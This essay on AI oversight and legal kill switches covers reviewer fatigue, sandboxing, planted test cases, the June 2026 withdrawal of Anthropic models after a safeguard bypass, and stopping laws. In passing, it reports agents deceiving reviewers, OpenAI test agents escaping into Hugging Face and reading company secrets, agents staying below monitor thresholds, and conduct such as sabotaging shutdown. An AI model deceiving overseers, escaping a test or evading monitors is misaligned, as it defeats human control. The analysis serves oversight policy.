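Extra time seems to help mainly when the reviewer can use it to do something, such as call the engineer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises experiments in which people searched for rare targets. Forcing them to respond more slowly did not help them find more, and neither did having two people search together. Looking for an object in a picture is much simpler than reviewing code, but the findings are a reason to doubt a rule that only makes the reviewer wait ten minutes.

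There is little direct evidence on people who oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most earlier work consists of artificial tasks or conceptual arguments. Companies could learn more by measuring their own reviewers, for example by checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that setting a target would distort the measurement. If Fennimore rewarded long reviews, people would leave the review window open while doing something else.

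### Send people fewer decisions

Reviewers can't give ten minutes to each of 200 requests a day. One way to send them fewer is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to anything valuable, and require approval only for actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The same reduction would bring Fennimore's 200 requests down to 32.

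The figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show that people judged the remaining ones better. There is still good reason to expect some improvement, because fatigue and delivery pressure can lead people to keep approving prompts even when they don't trust the agent any more than before. The main danger is a badly configured sandbox. If the old settings file with the database password is inside it, the agent can use the password without anyone seeing a prompt, unless the sandbox also blocks its connection to the database.

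Someone also has to decide which agent activity is important enough for a person to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity at the leading AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review. The percentage alone isn't enough to judge whether this is safe. It could be reasonable if the automated filters select the right cases, but dangerous if an agent can learn to stay below their threshold.

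### Phishing training and its small effects

Most companies already try to make their staff harder to deceive by training them to recognise phishing messages, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many send simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of a large US healthcare organisation over eight months in 2023. They compared four kinds of lesson with a control group that saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups clicked phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no significant difference to how often they clicked.

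The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. An attacker who can keep trying, as an agent can, doesn't need any single message to fool most people.

One explanation is that hardly anyone took the lessons. Only people who clicked on a message saw one, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

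*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, found that this kind of training did not make people more resilient to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a benefit but attributed it to the regular reminder of the threat, not to the lesson. It also found that training could make employees overconfident.

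These studies measured clicks on links, and a professional reviewer examining one code change should do better than a nurse going through email. But the studies give Fennimore little reason to think an annual course on deceptive agents would protect it.

Lain and colleagues had more success when they let employees report suspicious emails. The company detected new campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. This approach works even if only a few people notice, as long as the company acts on their reports. At Fennimore, one report of a suspicious request could put similar requests on hold for every reviewer.

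### Plant test cases

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tell the screener at once that the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who score below a set standard must take further training.

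Fennimore could do the same with harmless requests that look like deceptions, such as a change whose description leaves out part of what it does. The program must reverse the change automatically if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers who miss a test should get a break or more practice, because if they are punished they will start refusing anything unusual.

It is less clear whether the tests themselves improve detection. Of the seven remedies tried in the search experiments, only the bursts of common targets described earlier helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

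The stronger reason to plant deliberate flaws in agents' activity is to measure how well oversight works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes placing such flaws throughout that activity, counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people, and timing each stage from the agent's action to the repair. US medical laboratories already have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

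A company needs more than a handful of tests. A reviewer who misses 20% of deceptions has an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. With 30 tests, the chance of catching them all falls to about 0.1%. The results also apply only to the kinds of deception that someone thought to plant.

### Fennimore's new approval path

Fennimore now lets its agent edit code and run tests in a sandbox without asking anyone. Four kinds of action need approval: reading live customer data, using a new credential, moving money, and releasing code. The program holds each request and writes it to a log that the agent can't change.

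The reviewer sees the action, its effects and whether Fennimore can undo it. They record a first opinion before opening the agent's explanation. For live data and money, a second approver from finance checks the database's log and calls the engineer on the number in the staff directory. If either approver lacks evidence, the request fails, and a second attempt to reach the same data pauses the agent.

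At 2:10 a.m., the agent asks to copy the 40,000 records. The program holds the request until morning because slow invoices aren't urgent enough to wake the two approvers. At 9 a.m., the engineer says on the phone that they never allowed the copying, and both approvers refuse the request. If the engineer had allowed it, the company would have lost one night's work on the invoices.

If five requests a day need both approvers, and each approver spends ten minutes on every request, the new path takes 100 minutes of Fennimore's staff time a day. If it cuts the share of deceptions that rest on shared evidence from 50% to 10%, and the chance of fooling each approver from 20% to 10%, the share of deceptions that fool both falls from 12% to 1.9%. Nobody has measured whether these defences achieve reductions close to these, so Fennimore would have to test them with planted cases. The path would still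 fail if the engineer lied on the phone, or if the manager told both approvers to hurry up.

### Should some agents not be used at all?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the rapid adoption of AI, thinks human review can't make some deployments safe. It advises against using agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. More generally, it recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, if people use its output for safety-critical decisions, or if automated systems process that output without cleaning it first.

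AI Now's main objection is that today's models can't reliably separate instructions from the data they read, which it considers an inherent limit of their design. Having a person approve each action doesn't remove that weakness. AI Now also discourages more restricted deployments in which developers work under time pressure, because automation bias and fatigue would keep them from intervening meaningfully. The evidence on double-checking and phishing training supports this doubt about human reviewers.

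The case for review is strongest when narrow permissions leave the reviewer little to catch. Fennimore could use one agent to read customers' emails. That agent could not run code, and its only output would be a form containing an invoice number and an amount. A second agent could write code but would be able to read only files written by Fennimore's staff. A malicious email might still produce a wrong refund request, but a reviewer could compare the request with the invoice in a minute, and the refund limit would cap the loss.

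When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would justify giving agents more autonomy, developers asked for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo actions in more than half of their responses. AI Now's rule is also largely about permissions, since it is against combining untrusted data with powerful access. Splitting the work between two agents avoids much of that combination, provided ordinary software checks the form before anything acts on it.

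But most coding agents read outside software and run code, so AI Now's rule would exclude many useful ones, including some whose worst mistake would be easy to reverse. For these, a sandbox and a careful reviewer seem a reasonable alternative to a ban. The argument for a ban is much stronger when a job can't be divided. An agent defending a power company's network has to read files that attackers wrote, run code and act within seconds. Narrow permissions would stop it from doing the job, and a reviewer who took ten minutes to make a phone call would be too late.

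## Who can order a stop from outside the company?

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most capable model, which it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

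### The evidence behind the June order

Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It had offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department used its power over exports because the United States has no law for stopping an AI model. It has not published the order, so most of what is known about its evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that received it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a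 way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But officials who hear about a bypass on a Friday can't yet know whether it also unlocks abilities unique to that model, and the full review took about two weeks.

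The company also warned that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry, since it suspects no developer can yet build safeguards that resist every bypass. It still wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators and quicker warnings about bypasses.

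That same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, and the request was based only on voluntary agreements.

### What the law provides in December 2026

A few laws and bills do deal with stopping an AI system directly. They differ in who may act and when.

| Provision | Who may order a stop | On what trigger | Who carries it out |
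|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) (not yet applied) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | That person's judgement | The same person, with a control the provider has built |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) (not yet applied) | The company using a high-risk system | Reason to think the system may present a risk | The same company, by suspending its own use |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (in force) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The developer, provider or user who receives the request |
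| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force) | The competent state agency | A serious incident | The developer or provider |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" that has already happened | The company that operates the system |

The European rules in the table cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14(4)(e) requires a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. Neither rule applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

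Even then, public authorities will have to order a company to act, because they won't be able to shut down a system themselves. A national authority can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, but may have to allow the company up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

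Korea's law has a clear trigger, but the science minister may only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown. A company that receives an order must comply unless it has good cause not to, and a company that never built a shutdown might argue that this is good cause. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

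Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete of those Perez examined. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The state can also require a suspension, whether or not they have failed to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authority can also intervene before any incident if there is a risk of serious harm.

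### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the system down.

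After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident is covered if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown order, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It is also covered if unintended conduct kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would then verify this. A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would lose money by paying the fine to keep the system running.

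The definition does not fit the events of 2026 well. In the June case, people got round the safeguards and the model did what they asked, so the Act probably would not have authorised the order. The Hugging Face attack looks much more like a covered incident, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the structured testing ended when the agents left the test environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than in court during an emergency.

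A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would therefore have an answer within seven days, compared with the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. However, that answer would come from the office that gave the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting.

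Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that Congress had to pass the bill that year. The bill was still with a House subcommittee in early October. Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S. 5417, among other proposals to require kill switches, and it was still a proposal in mid-November. McEachran adds the AI Emergency Button Act, which the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced in the House on 24 September, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents.

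The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government make developers hold back dangerous models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Neither it nor the two rival proposals Transformer describes had become law by 4 December.

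The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. A June executive order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models, but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. An accord that leading AI companies signed with the president on 29 September recommends controls and audits but does not cover halting a system.

### California and the United Kingdom

California has not yet given anyone the power to stop a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model, its training and every derivative they controlled. His executive order of 18 September 2026 revives parts of that bill, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order asks experts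 to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one. Five days later, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers, who will also consider placing independent checkers inside AI companies.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline's quotation continues "created in the US", which suggests the argument that a British switch would not stop an American model. That is true of a model running on American servers, but a country can still protect itself from a product it did not make. China grounded the American-built Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and Europe's regulator did so the next day, both before the United States. A British order could similarly cut off British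 customers or data centres, though it would not stop an agent attacking British networks from abroad.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty laws, standards and company commitments on AI, and found binding ones in seven: the EU AI Act, two laws in Korea, two sets of rules in China, and one law each in Vietnam and California. The Californian law counts even though its stopping rule only requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labels that mark content as AI-made, while the system keeps running for everyone else.

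The proportion slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty entries are similar state laws about companion chatbots. Counting them as one entry leaves 28, of which 12 are international texts, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. Without those 12, the proportion is seven of 16 national and regional entries.

Only three of the seven laws provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's. The others provide for suspending a service, ending a licence or ordering a company to correct a breach. Because the European duties have been postponed, only the Korean and Vietnamese rules on stopping a system apply today.

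### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez's other survey covers what has happened in practice, using 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify each incident separately, following fixed instructions. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 ended as follows.

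| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as the developer withdrawing it | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Public bodies ordered 99 of the 241 stops, about three times as many as came from built-in switches. For example, California suspended a driverless-car company's testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

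How far to trust the figures depends partly on the coding. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but most incidents had no stop, so two careless coders would also agree often. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement and that the models got a little less than half of the way from there to 100%. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez points out that kappa gives low scores when most cases fall into one category. He settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents with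 no stop to about 86%.

Agreement isn't accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, choosing mostly difficult ones, and changed five.

A bigger problem is that the database covers only reported harms. If a built-in switch halts a robot before it hurts anyone, there may be nothing to report, so the switches that work best are the least likely to appear. The 80% is therefore not the failure rate of stopping mechanisms in general.

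Perez also asked what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. He concludes that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem, but this is his least secure finding. He has no agreement score for classifying gaps as "legal" or "technical", and his instructions classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although the technology to screen for them reliably is also missing.

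The pattern reverses for agents. Of the 35 agent incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, six involved software agents, and one involved another system. The six software cases are weak evidence of what Fennimore would be missing at 2:10 a.m.

### Authority in one place and control in another

In June, the Commerce Department wanted to cut off foreign users, but Anthropic's only immediately available control cut off everyone. Perez finds similar mismatches throughout the law, where those with the authority to order a stop often can't carry it out, and those able to stop a system may have no duty to do so.

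Under European law, the company responsible for the stop button can be different from the one running the model. If a recruitment firm buys a high-risk hiring system and sells it under its own name, the firm becomes the "provider" and takes on the provider's duties, including the stop button, while the original developer may still run the model. The Act requires the developer to give the firm reasonable technical access for meeting the product rules, but doesn't mention helping in an emergency.

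In other countries it may be unclear who should act. Any agency head in Korea may order an emergency shutdown, so each could wait for another to act. The American executive order gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a leader, and none of them was involved when the government stopped a model in June. Officials would do well to learn before an incident who controls each stopping mechanism and how to reach them at any hour.

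The law also doesn't cover some of the places described earlier where someone could stop an agent. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers an agent's program runs on, the chips or the power supply. No law provides for stopping a system at several places at once, either. An order to the model's developer alone would leave Fennimore's copying job running.

Authorities also depend on companies to tell them that something is wrong. In Europe, the firm using a high-risk system has to judge the risk itself, using the provider's instructions. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within fifteen days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the law gives the office no power to stop the model. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a report on day fifteen would have helped an investigation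 but come too late for anyone to order a stop.

Courts and regulators have a similar difficulty checking that a company has obeyed an order. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But models are quick to copy, and an outsider can't easily tell whether every copy is gone. The order relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted them.

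### What company frameworks say about a running model

The leading developers have published safety frameworks that say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Almost all of these commitments concern models that are not yet in use. Anthropic's policy commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of the three competitive situations it covers. Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risk was unacceptable. OpenAI would halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Perez found nothing in the three frameworks about stopping a model already in operation.

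A "halt" to development can also be less complete than a reader would probably expect. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's critical level for hacking. It paused the internal work that did not meet stronger security rules, moved the model into isolated test environments and continued developing it. That may have been a sensible response.

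Microsoft's 2022 standard for its AI products goes further by asking developers to describe how they would roll a system back or switch features off, and how long that would take to reach every user. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for one of its purposes, the company must fix it, stop promoting that use or discontinue the system. But the standard doesn't require anyone to build a way to interrupt the system, and Microsoft's newer draft code, described earlier, is about how the model should behave.

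The European code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a promise about released models. Companies that sign it agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its risks to be unacceptable.

The frameworks commit companies to less than they can do. Anthropic withdrew two models when ordered to, and OpenAI's 30-minute procedure applies to running tests. To turn these abilities into commitments, a company would have to state in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw a model that customers are paying for.

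### Should governments have this power?

Supporters of giving governments the power to stop AI systems doubt that companies will do it themselves. In Hall's article, Michael Vermeer of RAND argues that even a company with a working switch would have little reason to use it, because shutting down would disrupt its operations and weaken it against competitors. A company that stops alone loses customers to rivals that carry on. A public order can bind every company, and a legislature and the courts can hold an official accountable for giving it or failing to. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model, according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

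The June order supports both sides. It showed that a government can have a model withdrawn in an evening without publishing its reasons. A government could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a real emergency. This is an argument against secret orders more than against public powers, since the United States had no kill-switch law in June and the government used a law written for exports instead. A statute that required evidence and allowed an appeal would have constrained it more.

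But an appeal doesn't always constrain a determined government. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the halt because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. A higher court held that this was not contempt, because the first ruling covered only the first order. Meanwhile, drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. Perez cites an estimate that the region lost about 60,000 jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

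A mistaken order against a widely used model could be just as disruptive. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Both the vetoed California bill and the AI Kill Switch Act would require somebody to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Hospitals and banks would also need a way to work without the model, and they would have to arrange it before any order was issued.

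Under the stopping rule from earlier, a narrower order can be justified at a lower chance of attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly withdrawing a model costs its users $1 billion and failing to stop a real attack costs $9 billion. The government should withdraw the model only if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If it can instead block the one dangerous use for $50 million, and this works equally well, it should act if the chance is above about 0.6%. Regulators already use narrow measures on cars. The 2023 US recall of two million Teslas over their driver-assistance software was done through a software update, so the cars stayed on the road.

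Perez would let an agency order companies to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The orders could go to companies that supply computing, host models or carry agents' requests. Each order would give reasons, limit the disruption to others, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was needed. The companies would have to agree on a shutdown plan before deployment. These requirements address much of the worry about abuse, but error is harder to prevent because the agency would still depend on the developer's evidence. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings.

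The need for speed is a weaker argument for letting governments order a stop than it first appears. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after a security tool there raised an alarm. To prevent this, a government would have had to learn of the alarm, work out what was happening, consult and write an order in that time. Only the company, or software it had set up beforehand, could have acted soon enough.

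A public authority can help more with the decision to restart than with the decision to stop. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet within about a day. Someone outside the company would have had time on 6 July to ask what had changed, as aviation regulators do before a grounded aircraft flies again. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a stop, but it doesn't provide for that check before a restart.
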